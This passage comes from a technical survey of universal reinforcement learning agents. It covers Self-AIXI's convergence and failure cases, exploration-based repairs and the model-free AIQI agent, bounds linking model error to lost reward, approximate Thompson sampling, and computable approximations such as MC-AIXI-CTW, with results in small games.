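To evaluate an action, Self-AIXI assumes that it takes the action now and afterwards behaves as ζ predicts, in a world that behaves as ξ predicts. It optimizes only the current action, choosing the one with the highest expected value.

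A two-step task adapted from *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) shows how this can work. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it starts the task and finishes, 0 if it starts and quits, and 0.2 if it skips the task. The task repeats. Suppose ζ initially gives finishing a probability of 0.5. The agent then estimates the value of starting at 0.5, which is more than the 0.2 for skipping, so it starts. At the second step, finishing gives a reward of 1 and quitting gives 0, so the agent finishes, whatever ζ predicted. After updating on that action, ζ gives finishing a higher probability next time. The estimated value of starting rises towards 1 as the task repeats, so the agent learns the value of a two-step plan without searching two steps ahead.

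### The convergence theorem

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's value approaches AIXI's under geometric discounting. Write πS for Self-AIXI's policy. The theorem says that the gap between Vmax(ξ, h) and V(πS, ξ, h) goes to zero on average over the histories that πS produces in the true environment μ. It makes three assumptions:

- M contains μ.
- P contains πS.
- πS is "sensible off-policy", which restricts how badly the agent would do after actions it doesn't take.

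If P contains πS, the dominance argument applies to ζ, so ζ's predictions of the agent's future actions merge with its actual actions. From then on, the agent can gain almost nothing by changing a single action and then behaving as ζ predicts. If a change did help, the agent would make it, and ζ would come to predict it.

The off-policy condition is needed to get from "no single change helps" to "no change of plan helps". Let the shortfall at a history be the difference, under ξ, between the best possible value and the value of the behavior that ζ predicts. At each step, some action leads to the largest expected shortfall. The condition says that, on average, this shortfall is at most 1 + α times the shortfall after the agent's own action, where 1 + α is less than 1/γ and γ is the discount factor. If single changes gain less than β on average, the average shortfall is then below

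β / (1 − γ(1 + α))

With γ = 0.9, α = 0.05 and β = 0.001, this is about 0.018. Catt and colleagues conjectured that Self-AIXI meets the condition except in some exotic environment classes.

The theorem compares the two agents' values under ξ. To compare their values in μ, Catt and colleagues also assume that ξ's predictions about the consequences of AIXI's policy become correct along Self-AIXI's histories. On-policy merging doesn't ensure this when the two agents would act differently. Even if Self-AIXI fully converges, it is only as good as AIXI, and a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI walking in circles.

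### Putting the agent's policy in the class

A designer can easily add the mixture ξ to M, because mixing ξ with the old members in their old proportions gives ξ again. Adding πS to P is harder because of the grain of truth problem. The new member changes ζ, which may change πS into another policy that is not in P.

Catt and colleagues left the search for a suitable class to future work. Wyeth and colleagues supplied one, the class of policies that programs with a shared reflective oracle can carry out. This class makes the assumption about P achievable but doesn't establish the off-policy condition. Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody had shown that condition to hold for any combination of policy and environment classes.

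### How a bad habit locks itself in

The two-step task also shows how Self-AIXI can fail even when P contains its policy. Suppose P has two policies that always skip the task. If they ever started it, "skip-and-finish" would finish and "skip-and-quit" would quit. If ζ gives them weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the agent values starting at 0.1 and skipping at 0.2, so it skips. It would finish if it started, so its own policy is skip-and-finish. But because both policies always skip, seeing itself skip never changes their weights. The agent predicts each of its actions correctly, yet it earns 0.2 per task when it could earn 1.

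Adding the optimal policy to P with a weight of 5% wouldn't help. The agent would still value starting at less than 0.2, and its first skip would rule out the optimal policy. This is a problem for Catt and colleagues' suggestion that Self-AIXI will still perform well if some policy in P is close to optimal in KL divergence. They expected to prove this with known bounds for Bayesian mixtures. Those bounds apply to ζ, but they limit its errors in predicting the actions the agent takes, and here it makes no such errors.

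Meulemans and colleagues prove that the same failure can occur when the classes are universal. In the simplest version of their example, the agent can play "up" or "down":

- "Up" pays R at each step as long as the agent has never played "down".
- "Down" pays 1 if the previous action was also "down", and 0 otherwise.
- "Up" immediately after "down" pays 0.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and R is 0.85. Switching to "down" for good is worth 0.9, because the agent loses only the first reward. AIXI therefore plays "down" forever, and its value rises to 1. Self-AIXI expects to return to "up" after one "down". It would earn nothing on either step, so it values "down" at no more than 0.81, even if every later reward is 1. It therefore plays "up" forever, and its value stays at 0.85.

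The agent's expectation comes from the choice of universal Turing machine. Meulemans and colleagues construct a machine that gives its shortest codes to copies of a single program, which encodes this environment and the policy of always playing "up". Ten copies, with codes of 1 to 10 bits, have 99.9% of the total weight. The construction also ensures that ζ still predicts "up" after a hypothetical "down". The agent's beliefs about the world are almost exactly right, but it has a false belief about what it would do next, whereas under Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior the false belief was about the world.

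The off-policy condition fails here because it allows the agent's shortfall to increase by less than 11%, but the shortfall at least doubles. While the agent plays "up", the shortfall is 0.9 − 0.85 = 0.05. After a "down", the best possible value is 1 and the predicted behavior is worth at most 0.9, so the shortfall is at least 0.1.

As with other dogmatic machines, this doesn't show that a typical Self-AIXI behaves this badly. The loss in the proof is also limited, since R must lie between γ² and γ. With γ = 0.9, Self-AIXI ends up less than 0.19 below AIXI, but with γ = 0.5, the difference can be almost 0.75.

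Catt and colleagues consider the separate self-model a safety advantage because people can analyze it on its own. But in both examples, comparing the self-model's predictions with the agent's record would reveal no error. An inspector would have to examine what the model predicts after actions the agent never takes.

### Why exploration helps

Kim and Lee repair Self-AIXI by making it explore. The modified agent takes the action that looks best with probability 1 − τ and otherwise picks an action uniformly at random, a rule usually called ε-greedy exploration. They show that, for any tolerance ε above zero, a small enough τ makes the agent approximately optimal. With probability 1, the gap between its value in μ and the best possible value eventually stays at or below ε, or at most negligibly above it. M must still contain μ, and P must still contain the agent's policy, including its random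 exploration, but the result needs no off-policy condition.

In the two-step task, let τ be 0.1, so that at each step the agent takes the action it prefers with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05. Suppose ζ assigns 10% of its weight to policies that prefer to finish and 90% to policies that prefer to quit. Starting looks worth about 0.14, so the agent prefers to skip. Eventually it starts by accident and very probably finishes. Finishing once multiplies the odds in favor of the finishing policies by 19 and raises their weight to 68%. Starting then looks worth about 0.66, so the agent begins starting tasks on purpose.

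The general proof has the same logic. When beliefs merge with the truth, the total variation distance β between the predicted and actual future goes to zero. Without exploration, this says nothing about what would follow an action the agent never takes, because that future has probability zero. With exploration, every sequence of L actions has a probability of at least

(τ / number of actions)^L

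The average error along any such sequence is therefore at most 2β divided by this probability. Since L is fixed and β goes to zero, the error goes to zero too. The agent's estimates become accurate for every course of action up to L steps long, including those it almost never follows.

The agent therefore chooses a nearly optimal single action at every position it could reach in those L steps. Kim and Lee then bound the current shortfall, now measured in μ. It is at most the loss from the current choice plus γ times the expected shortfall one step later. Applying this L times leaves an unknown shortfall L steps away, which discounting reduces to at most γ^L. Apart from the errors that go to zero, the total is at most

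γ^L + 2τ/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, τ = 0.001 and L = 29, this is about 0.07.

The proof gives little indication of how long this takes. With two actions and these settings, a particular sequence of 29 actions may have a probability of only about 10^−96. The proof guarantees a shortfall below 0.1 only once β falls below about 3 × 10^−97. An agent that generalizes well from similar situations might succeed much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

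Permanent exploration also brings back the danger of traps, which is partly why Catt and colleagues chose convergence to AIXI as their goal. If a fatal action is always available, an agent that never stops exploring will eventually take it at random, even if it knows the action is fatal.

### When the class leaves out the agent's policy

Exploration can't make up for a policy that is missing from P. Suppose no policy in P finishes more than 10% of the tasks it starts. The exploring agent occasionally starts a task by accident, and it finishes 95% of the tasks it starts this way. This evidence shifts ζ's weight to the policies that finish 10% of the time, because they are the closest to the truth. Starting a task still looks worth at most 0.1, so the agent keeps skipping tasks.

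An outside check could at least detect this misspecification, because the agent finishes 95% of the tasks it starts while its self-model predicts 10%. Without the accidental starts, there would be no completion rate to compare with that prediction.

In practice, a designer would probably use a trained sequence predictor instead of an exact mixture. Catt and colleagues suggest large language models for this, but acknowledge that Self-AIXI's guarantees don't carry over to a black-box predictor.

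### AIQI, an agent without a world model

Kim and Lee also introduce AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), which predicts its return instead of percepts or its own actions. The return is the discounted reward the agent will collect over the next H steps if it takes a given action now. AIQI chooses the action with the highest predicted return, except that it explores at random with probability τ. It is "model-free" because it learns the values of actions without modeling the environment. According to Kim and Lee, all earlier agents with optimality proofs in this general setting used environment models.

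The agent learns a step's return only H steps later. AIQI therefore uses N predictors, where N is at least H, and each predictor handles every N-th step. By the time a predictor makes its next forecast, the agent knows the return for that predictor's previous step. Each predictor is a Bayesian mixture, and AIQI rounds each return down to one of a fixed number of levels to keep the set of possible outcomes finite.

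AIQI's grain of truth condition requires each predictor's class to contain the true distribution of returns, given the history and the action, when AIQI itself acts in μ. A return depends on how the world responds and on what the agent does next, so an error about either can violate the condition. The condition is also circular, since AIQI's behavior depends on its predictors. Reflective oracles again supply a suitable class.

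Under this condition, AIQI has the same kind of guarantee as the exploring version of Self-AIXI. For a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, the theorem requires an exploration rate of at most 0.001, at least 1,000 levels of return, a horizon of 66 steps and 104 predictors. The proof needs the extra 38 predictors because it follows hypothetical courses of action for 38 steps. If several AIQI agents interact and each meets the condition, their policies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. Kim and Lee also tested a computable version of AIQI in small games.

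### Learning from another policy's data

AIQI's guarantee covers only histories that its own actions produce. In off-policy learning, the agent learns from a record of another policy's behavior, such as a human demonstrator's. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail in this setting even with unlimited data. The two-step task comes from their proof.

Suppose finishing a task gives a reward of 1, skipping it gives 0.2, and starting without finishing gives 0. The observed policy starts some tasks and skips others, but finishes only 10% of those it starts, so starting gives an average reward of 0.1. AIQI's estimates converge to these averages, so it prefers to skip, even though starting and finishing would be better. More data from the same policy only confirms the estimates, which are correct for an agent that goes on to behave like the observed one.

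Kim and Lee use a discount factor of ½ in this case. The reward arrives at the second step, so the normalized return is a quarter of the reward, or 0.025 for starting and 0.05 for skipping. The proof shows that rounding won't hide this difference only if AIQI uses more than 40 levels of return. Over the whole future, the best policy is worth 1/3, while always skipping is worth 1/15.

AIXI can learn from the same record that starting and finishing earns a reward of 1, and then plan to do both. Hutter's self-optimization theorem covers this case because it applies to histories that any policy produces. Catt and colleagues prove a similar theorem for Self-AIXI, but their proof requires that ζ already predict behavior almost as good as that of a policy that learns to act optimally. If ζ has learned from a policy that finishes 10% of the time, this assumption fails, and Self-AIXI also assigns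 starting a value of 0.1. Catt and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that any interesting pair of classes meets all the theorem's assumptions.

If AIQI takes control, its own actions produce the new data, and its on-policy guarantee applies as long as its predictors meet the grain of truth condition. But the old data can delay the correction. Suppose the agent estimates the value of starting by a simple average and has watched 1,000 starts, of which 100 led to a finish. It must finish 126 tasks itself before the average rises above 0.2. With two actions and an exploration rate of 0.005, it starts a task by accident about once in 400 tasks, so the correction takes about 50,000 tasks.

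## How does an error in the model become a loss of reward?

A wrong model reduces an agent's reward only if it leads the agent to a worse action. If the model's errors are small enough, we can bound this loss. But the bound grows with the agent's horizon, and it holds only if the model is accurate about actions the agent may never have tried.

### From one-step errors to values

Let μ be the true environment and μ̂ the model the agent plans with. Suppose the same policy π acts in both, and that after any history their forecasts of the next percept differ by at most ε in total variation distance. We can then imagine running the two worlds side by side so that they produce the same percept with probability at least 1 − ε at each step. After k steps, their histories are still identical with probability at least (1 − ε)^k. Rewards are equal until the histories diverge, and can differ by at most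 1 afterwards. With a geometric discount factor γ, adding up the possible differences gives

|V(π, μ) − V(π, μ̂)| ≤ ε / (1 − γ(1 − ε)) ≤ ε / (1 − γ)

This is a version of the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, proved the tighter bound for Markov decision processes and showed that no better one is possible. In their worst case, the true world gives a reward of 1 at every step, while the model predicts a probability ε at each step of entering a state where the reward is 0 forever.

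When ε is 0.001 and γ is 0.99, the simple bound ε/(1 − γ) is 0.1 and the tighter one is 0.091. When γ is 0.999, the simple bound is 1, which is uninformative, and the tighter one is 0.5. A discount of 0.999 is equivalent to a 0.001 chance at each step that the world ends, so the model's first mistake is about as likely to come before the end as after it. The simple bound is looser because it counts another 0.001 of misplaced probability at every step, even when there is none left to misplace.

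Errors about rewards alone don't accumulate in this way. If the model predicts every change of state correctly but its predicted rewards are each off by 0.01, the normalized value is off by at most 0.01 at any horizon. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) separates the error at each step into a wrong response in a given state and the gap between the simulated and real states, and the horizon factor comes from that gap.

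Making ε small enough for a long horizon is hard. Pinsker's inequality guarantees an ε of 0.001 only if the KL divergence is at most 0.000002 nats at each step. A divergence of 0.01 nats guarantees only an ε of 0.07, which allows a value gap of 0.88 when γ is 0.99. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that improvements must come from how the model is trained, since no tighter analysis is available.

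### Planning on the wrong model

So far, the policy was the same in both worlds. A planner instead chooses π̂, the best policy in the model, when it should have chosen π*, the best policy in the true environment. Its loss is the sum of three terms:

- V(π*, μ) − V(π*, μ̂), the amount by which the model undervalues the best policy.
- V(π*, μ̂) − V(π̂, μ̂), which is never positive, because π̂ is the best policy in the model.
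- V(π̂, μ̂) − V(π̂, μ), the amount by which the model overvalues the chosen policy.

The loss is therefore at most twice the value gap. For example, if two policies are worth 0.6 and 0.4 and the model values both at 0.5, each estimate is off by 0.1, but an agent that picks the worse policy loses 0.2. If ε is 0.001, the planner's loss is at most about 0.18 when γ is 0.99. When γ is 0.999, the bound is about 1 and guarantees nothing. If the planner finds a policy that is only within κ of the best in the model, its loss rises by at most κ.

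This argument holds only if the model is accurate for both π̂ and π*. Bayesian convergence applies only to the policy that the agent follows. If the class M contains μ, on-policy value convergence eliminates the overvaluation of π̂ in the long run, but it may not eliminate the undervaluation of π*. The agent that stayed with the safe button forever did not overvalue that button in the long run, and its entire loss of ½ came from undervaluing the other one.

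If M omits μ, even the overvaluation can persist. The agent that settled on the wrong heads rate kept expecting to profit from betting on tails, however often it lost.

### Why planners find optimistic errors

A planner picks the policy with the highest estimated reward, so it tends to pick one whose reward the model overestimates. Suppose a robot's map of 1,000 squares is correct except at one square, where it shows an opening in a solid wall. The map's average error is only 0.001 per square. But if the opening looks like a shortcut, the planner sends the robot there on every trip. The error at that step is 1, so the bound for ε = 0.001 doesn't apply.

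Searching through more plans makes this worse, even if the errors are zero on average. Suppose 1,000 plans are each worth 0.5, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 0.82 on average. Now add a plan worth 0.7 that the model values correctly. With only ten of the other plans, the chance that at least one looks better is about 21%. With 1,000, it is almost certain, and the agent gets 0.5 when it could have had 0.7.

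A Bayesian with a correct prior avoids this disappointment on average, because it allows for the chance that a high estimate is an error. If the plans' true values had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, it would lower an estimate of 0.82 to 0.66. An agent that assumes its model is more accurate than it is won't lower the estimate enough.

*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a version of the simulation lemma that replaces the worst-case error with the average error at the states and actions the policy visits in the model. This suggests that a designer can check a plan by testing the model only where the plan leads in the model. For the robot, that means looking at one wall. But each new plan needs a new check, and none of these checks would reveal that the model undervalues some other plan.

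*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that when the model's error is measured on data from a different policy, the bound on lost reward needs an extra term for the difference between that policy and the one under evaluation. Random exploration, as in Kim and Lee's modified Self-AIXI, controls the error for every short course of action, but the error bound grows exponentially with the length of the course of action.

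### When the posterior is approximate

Thompson sampling draws a model from the agent's posterior, its current weights, and plans on that model. When the posterior is exact, the true environment and the sampled one have the same distribution given the data, from the agent's point of view. The best achievable value is therefore the same in both on average, and a proof only has to bound the error at the chosen action. *Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* (2026) points out that with an approximate posterior, a proof also has to bound the error at the best action.

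Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, studied an agent that repeatedly chooses among slot machines. The agent's regret is the reward it loses compared with always playing the best machine. With an exact posterior and standard assumptions, regret over T steps grows no faster than about √T. Phan and colleagues proved that a small, constant error in the posterior can make regret grow in proportion to T, so the average loss per step does not shrink to zero.

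An error in the model can reduce reward by making the agent explore too much. Suppose machine A gives 0.1 more reward per step than machine B on average, and the exact posterior is almost certain that A is better. The approximation always leaves a 5% chance that B is better, so the agent plays B on 5% of steps and loses 5,000 in reward over a million steps. Yet the KL divergence from the exact posterior to the approximation is only about 0.05 nats.

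An approximation can also make the agent explore too little. Suppose machine A is better than machine B, but the exact posterior gives a 90% chance that B is better. The approximation rounds this up to 100%, so the agent plays B. If B's payouts carry no information about which machine is better, the exact posterior stays at 90% and the agent never tries A. The KL divergence from the approximation to the exact posterior is only 0.105 nats. Exact Thompson sampling would have tried A on 10% of steps and learned that it was better.

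In both cases, measuring the divergence in the opposite direction would reveal the problem. When the agent explores too much, the KL divergence from the approximation to the exact posterior grows without limit as the exact posterior becomes more certain of A. When it explores too little, the KL divergence from the exact posterior to the approximation is infinite, because the approximation gives probability 0 to something the exact posterior gives a 10% chance.

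Phan and colleagues found that a little forced exploration, such as picking a machine at random with probability 1/t at step t, fixes the second failure. The exact posterior then concentrates on the best machine. If the KL divergence from the approximation to the exact posterior stays below some constant, however large, the approximation must concentrate on that machine too, and the average regret per step goes to zero. Forced exploration doesn't help an agent that explores too much, since its exact posterior already concentrates on the best machine.

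### Conditions that restore low regret

One solution is to make the approximation more accurate as data accumulate. In *On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms*, Mazumdar, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020) draw samples with a random walk that drifts towards more probable parameters. Each walk starts from the previous round's sample, so a fixed number of steps per round is enough. They prove that regret grows only logarithmically with T if the reward distributions belong to a known family with suitably smooth, single-peaked densities.

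*Generalized Bayesian Upper Confidence Bound with Approximate Inference for Bandit Problems* (Huang, Lam and colleagues, 2022) allows the error to stay constant if the KL divergences in both directions are bounded. Under that condition, an agent that picks the machine with the highest upper quantile, instead of sampling, has regret of about √T, up to logarithmic factors. The researchers had to choose a less extreme quantile than the one that works best for an exact posterior, because approximation errors distort extreme quantiles the most.

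Huang, Lam and Zhang (2024), in *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits*, extended this approach to Thompson sampling when the expected reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their condition uses α-divergences, a family of measures that includes both KL divergences. Two of these, one with α above 1 and one with α below 0, must stay below some constant, which needn't be small.

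If the constant is 1 and the two values of α are 2 and −1, the condition implies that any event with probability p under the exact posterior has probability at least p²/3 and at most √(3p) under the approximation. An event with a 10% chance under the exact posterior gets at least 0.3%, so the agent can't ignore a plausible alternative. An event with a one-in-a-million chance gets at most 0.17%, so the agent can't keep testing an alternative that the evidence has ruled out.

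Huang and colleagues proved that regret then grows at the same rate as with an exact posterior, but with larger constants. For a Gaussian posterior and the limits above, one factor in their bound rises from about 6 to about 119. They also proved that limiting only one divergence can still let regret grow in proportion to T, though they caution that methods with only one limit may work well in practice.

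These theorems concern approximate inference within a correct model. Their conditions are also hard to verify because the exact posterior is usually unavailable, which is why the agent approximates it.

### When the representation is slightly wrong

An agent that can't store a separate value for every history has to generalize. A common method is to describe each situation and action by a list of d features and estimate the action's value as a weighted sum of them. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) shows that an agent planning over H steps may need a number of trials that grows exponentially with H, even if, for every policy, some weighted sum of the features predicts the values of all actions to within an error of order √(H/d).

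The difficulty appears in a simple tree where twenty left-or-right choices lead to one of about a million endpoints. One endpoint gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. Each endpoint has a random list of 6,000 features, scaled to length 1. These lists are nearly perpendicular to one another, so if we use the rewarding endpoint's list as the weights, the weighted sum is 1 for that endpoint and between −0.1 and 0.1 for every other. Similar lists work for the earlier choices.

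Wherever the reward is, some linear model is accurate to within 0.1. But the agent learns almost nothing from an endpoint with reward 0 about which other endpoint has reward 1, so it has to try about half a million endpoints on average. If a linear model were exactly right, 6,000 suitable measurements would determine its weights. The 2019 paper notes that a moderate number of samples is enough to fit the function when the distribution of the data is fixed, so the difficulty isn't in the fitting.

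Tor Lattimore, Csaba Szepesvári and Gellért Weisz showed in 2020 when approximate features do help. For a single choice among many actions, an agent that tries a few well-chosen ones can limit its loss to roughly the features' error times the square root of the number of features. With 6,000 features, an error of 0.1 gives a limit of 7.7, which guarantees nothing, while an error of 0.001 gives a limit of about 0.08.

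Hutter's 2014 work on state aggregation, which groups many histories into one state, is more encouraging. As Kim and Lee summarize it, any environment can be mapped to a Markov decision process whose best policy is nearly optimal in the original environment. The reduced model may make badly wrong predictions about what happens next, but its best policy is still nearly optimal if the histories in each group have nearly the same optimal value for each action.

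Suppose γ is ½ and two histories belong to the same group. After the first history, the best action gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state with value 0.2, so the action's value is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.6. After the second, the same action gives a reward of 0.4 and leads to a state with value 0.8, so the action's value is also 0.6. A reduced model that treats the two outcomes as equally likely predicts an average reward of 0.7 and an average next value of 0.5, so it also gives the action a value of 0.6. The model's prediction of the next state is off by ½ in total variation distance, and the simulation lemma allows a value gap of up to 0.67. The actual gap is zero because the errors in reward and next state cancel out.

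There can be few groups even if there are infinitely many histories. With two actions and values rounded to the nearest 0.01, there are at most 101² = 10,201 groups. Rounding introduces some error, which matters more at longer horizons.

In the tree, the linear features fail because the agent has to find the right weights by trial and error. With those weights, it would see a value of 1 for the correct turn and at most 0.1 for the other, so it would act perfectly. The accuracy of the representation therefore doesn't explain why aggregation succeeds and the linear features fail. Hutter's theorem guarantees that a good grouping exists, but as Kim and Lee point out, it doesn't provide a way to learn one. The tree needs only three groups of positions (those where left leads to the reward, those where right does, and those where neither does), but a designer who could sort the positions into these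 groups would already know where the reward was.

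## How close do computable versions come to the ideal agent?

No program can compute AIXI exactly. Programs can approximate some versions of it in principle, but the versions people have run leave out most of AIXI's environment class.

### What can a program approximate?

The basic obstacle is that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, as argued earlier. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, traces this argument to Hilary Putnam in 1963. A method that meets the weaker goal of doing as well as any algorithm can't be computable either.

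Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, give a similar argument about actions. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's policy. Then the class of environments AIXI considers would contain one that gives reward 0 while the agent does what AIXI would do, and reward 1 at every step after it first deviates. In this environment, AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from following its own policy. But the expected value of deviating would always be at least the environment's prior weight, because nothing AIXI observes is evidence against that environment. AIXI would eventually prefer to deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

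Some uncomputable quantities are harder to approximate than others. A program can approach the limit-computable ones, such as the policies that use reflective oracles, by making guesses that eventually settle, though it can't tell when they have. Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit-computable, because otherwise it can't guide practical research.

A program can converge on Solomonoff's forecasts by running more and more candidate programs for longer and longer, and adding up the weights of those whose output matches the history. Each total can only rise, but a forecast is a ratio of two totals, so it can move either way. Suppose the matching programs found so far have a total weight of 0.04, of which 0.02 belongs to programs that predict the next bit is 1. The forecast probability of a 1 is then 0.5. If the search finds another program of weight 0.01 that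 predicts 0, the forecast drops to 0.4. Finding one more program of the same weight that predicts 1 would raise it back to 0.5.

AIXI, as Hutter originally defined it, is not limit-computable. One difficulty is exact ties between actions, which the reflective-oracle agents needed their oracle to break. Another is that AIXI's class includes environments that can end, while the original definition counts rewards only in futures that go on forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives 0.01 and then zeros forever. Under the original definition, AIXI chooses the second action.

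Leike and Hutter fix both problems by counting every reward the agent receives and accepting any policy whose value is always within ε of the best. At least one such ε-optimal version of AIXI is limit-computable, even with an infinite horizon. Most of the remaining difficulty lies in learning rather than planning. If the agent already knows its environment, a program can compute an ε-optimal policy outright, provided that the environment never ends and that both it and the discount are computable.

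### Limits on time and program length

Limit-computability puts no bound on how long the guesses take to settle. Hutter's AIXItl avoids this problem by limiting program length to l bits and running time to t per step. As Veness and colleagues describe it, the agent runs all programs within these limits at every step and picks the output with the highest provable lower bound on its value. This guarantees that no program within the limits can prove a higher value, but the agent can pass over a program that would act very well and can't prove it.

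Each step takes up to about 2^l × t operations. Limiting program length to l = 100 bits, or roughly 12 characters of text, still allows about 10^30 programs.

Speed priors give less weight to programs that take a long time to run. Daniel Filan, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) that their version learns to predict data from any distribution that a program can estimate in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. Their prior is computable, but only in doubly exponential time. If computing it took 2^(2^n) operations for n symbols, ten symbols would take more than 10^308.

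The speed prior makes the forecasts computable by weakening the guarantee, which no longer covers computable worlds that need more than polynomial time. The predictor still needs much more computing power than the worlds it provably learns, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a world that contains the predictor.

### Do the approximations agree?

Two common objections to Solomonoff induction are that its prior depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine and that the prior is uncomputable. Defenders reply that the forecasts of different machines converge as data accumulate, and that computable approximations exist. Sven Neth argued in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2023) that these replies are in tension, because computable approximations don't always converge with one another.

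Two forecasters that approximate the prior with different time limits can keep disagreeing however much data they see. Suppose one discards every program that needs more than 1,000 steps per symbol, and the other discards those that need more than 2,000. If the data come from a program that needs 1,500 steps, and no faster program can predict them better than chance, the second forecaster learns the pattern while the first keeps giving each bit a probability of about ½.

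Sterkenburg notes that even for any two exact Solomonoff predictors, there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge. But no computable process has a positive probability of producing such a sequence, whereas the two forecasters with time limits disagree about the output of an ordinary program. Neth's objection therefore still matters in the worlds that Solomonoff induction is meant to cover. A designer who approximates the prior has to choose what to leave out, and data may never correct that choice.

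### Context trees and sampled search

Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW, the first version of AIXI that could run on an ordinary workstation. It replaces the mixture over all programs with a mixture over context trees, and it replaces exact planning with sampled search.

A context tree predicts the next bit from the most recent bits. For example, one tree might give 1 a probability of 0.9 if the last bit was 1, and look one bit further back if that bit was 0. Each tree learns its probabilities from observed frequencies, and smaller trees start with more weight. There are 458,330 tree shapes that look back at most five bits, and the experiments used depths of 32 to 96 bits.

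An algorithm called context tree weighting computes the exact mixture over all these trees without examining them one by one. Working up from the deepest branches, it averages, at each branching point, the probability of the data if the tree stops there with the probability if it branches further. Each update takes time proportional to the depth. The agent therefore does exact Bayesian inference on a much smaller class, so the error in its learning comes from misspecification rather than approximate inference.

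The planning, by contrast, is approximate. In the 4×4 grid game, exact lookahead over 12 steps would have 8^12, or about 69 billion, branches. The agent instead simulates a few hundred possible futures with its learned model and concentrates on the actions that have looked best so far. With enough simulations, its estimates converge to the exact values for that horizon. The agent would undervalue exploration whose benefits come beyond its short horizon, so Veness and colleagues also make it take random actions during training.

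The smaller class leaves out any world whose next percept depends on something too far back. In the grid game, an action and its percept take four bits, so a depth of 96 covers 24 steps. The agent couldn't use a password shown 30 steps earlier unless something in the recent history repeated it. Veness and colleagues add that a world needing a very large tree would take a prohibitive amount of experience to learn, and that the agent couldn't realistically handle real-world images or audio.

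Strictly speaking, the class also leaves out worlds with a short memory and fixed probabilities, because each tree in the class keeps revising its probabilities. This misspecification is almost harmless. The loss bound that still holds here implies that each leaf of the true tree adds less than 8 nats to the total loss over a million observations, and that the average error per step goes to zero.

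### Scores in small games

Veness and colleagues trained the agent on eight small games, then turned off exploration and measured its average reward over 5,000 steps. They listed the resources it needed for near-optimal play and compared its score with that of a simpler planner that tries each first action and then simulates random moves.

| Game | Training steps | Simulations per action | Average reward | With the simpler planner |
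|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

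In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the best possible average against this opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056, and the agent's score matches it to two decimal places. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent repeats rock after winning with rock and otherwise plays at random, so we can work out the best policy, which is to play scissors against the random moves and paper against the repeated rock. Scissors averages zero against random moves, but one time in three it loses to rock, and paper then wins the next step. This policy averages 0.25 per step, the same as the agent's score.

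These results show that the approximation can find the best policy in a small game, but they leave out what the agent loses while it trains. Five million steps is also a lot of training for a three-card game. The simpler planner did about as well in most of the games. Veness and colleagues attribute this to an accurate model mattering more in those tests than planning several steps ahead. The clear exception is extended tiger, in which the agent must listen for the tiger before standing up to open a door.

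The agent also played a version of Pacman with about 10^60 possible states, in which it saw only its immediate surroundings. The best possible score is unknown. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but it didn't learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors. Its history covered less than four steps and it planned only four steps ahead, which may explain some of these failures.

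### A comparison without planning

Kim and Lee compared MC-AIXI-CTW with AIQI-CTW, a computable version of their agent that predicts its return. Both agents use context trees, but AIQI-CTW needs no search, so it chooses actions much faster. They ran both agents eight times on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid, and AIQI-CTW performed better with the same computing time.

The comparison is weak evidence about which agent would eventually play better. AIQI-CTW ran for 100,000 steps and MC-AIXI-CTW for only 10,000, of which the first 5,000 were for learning. In Kuhn poker, 10,000 steps is 1/500 of the training that Veness and colleagues listed for near-optimal play. MC-AIXI-CTW also used fewer simulations per action than they listed, with 200 instead of 5,000 in rock-paper-scissors and 40 instead of 500 in the grid. Kim and Lee say they shortened the runs and reduced the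 search in the grid to keep the running time manageable, and they acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation.

The experiment also does not test AIQI's optimality theorem, because the agent divided returns into only 9 or 13 levels and left out the extra predictors that the proof uses.

The experiments measure both agents' performance in small worlds, most of which a context tree can predict well. None of these worlds has a permanent trap, and neither agent had a mentor or any other safety mechanism, so high scores are not evidence for or against the theorems about safe behavior.

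### Networks trained to imitate the mixture

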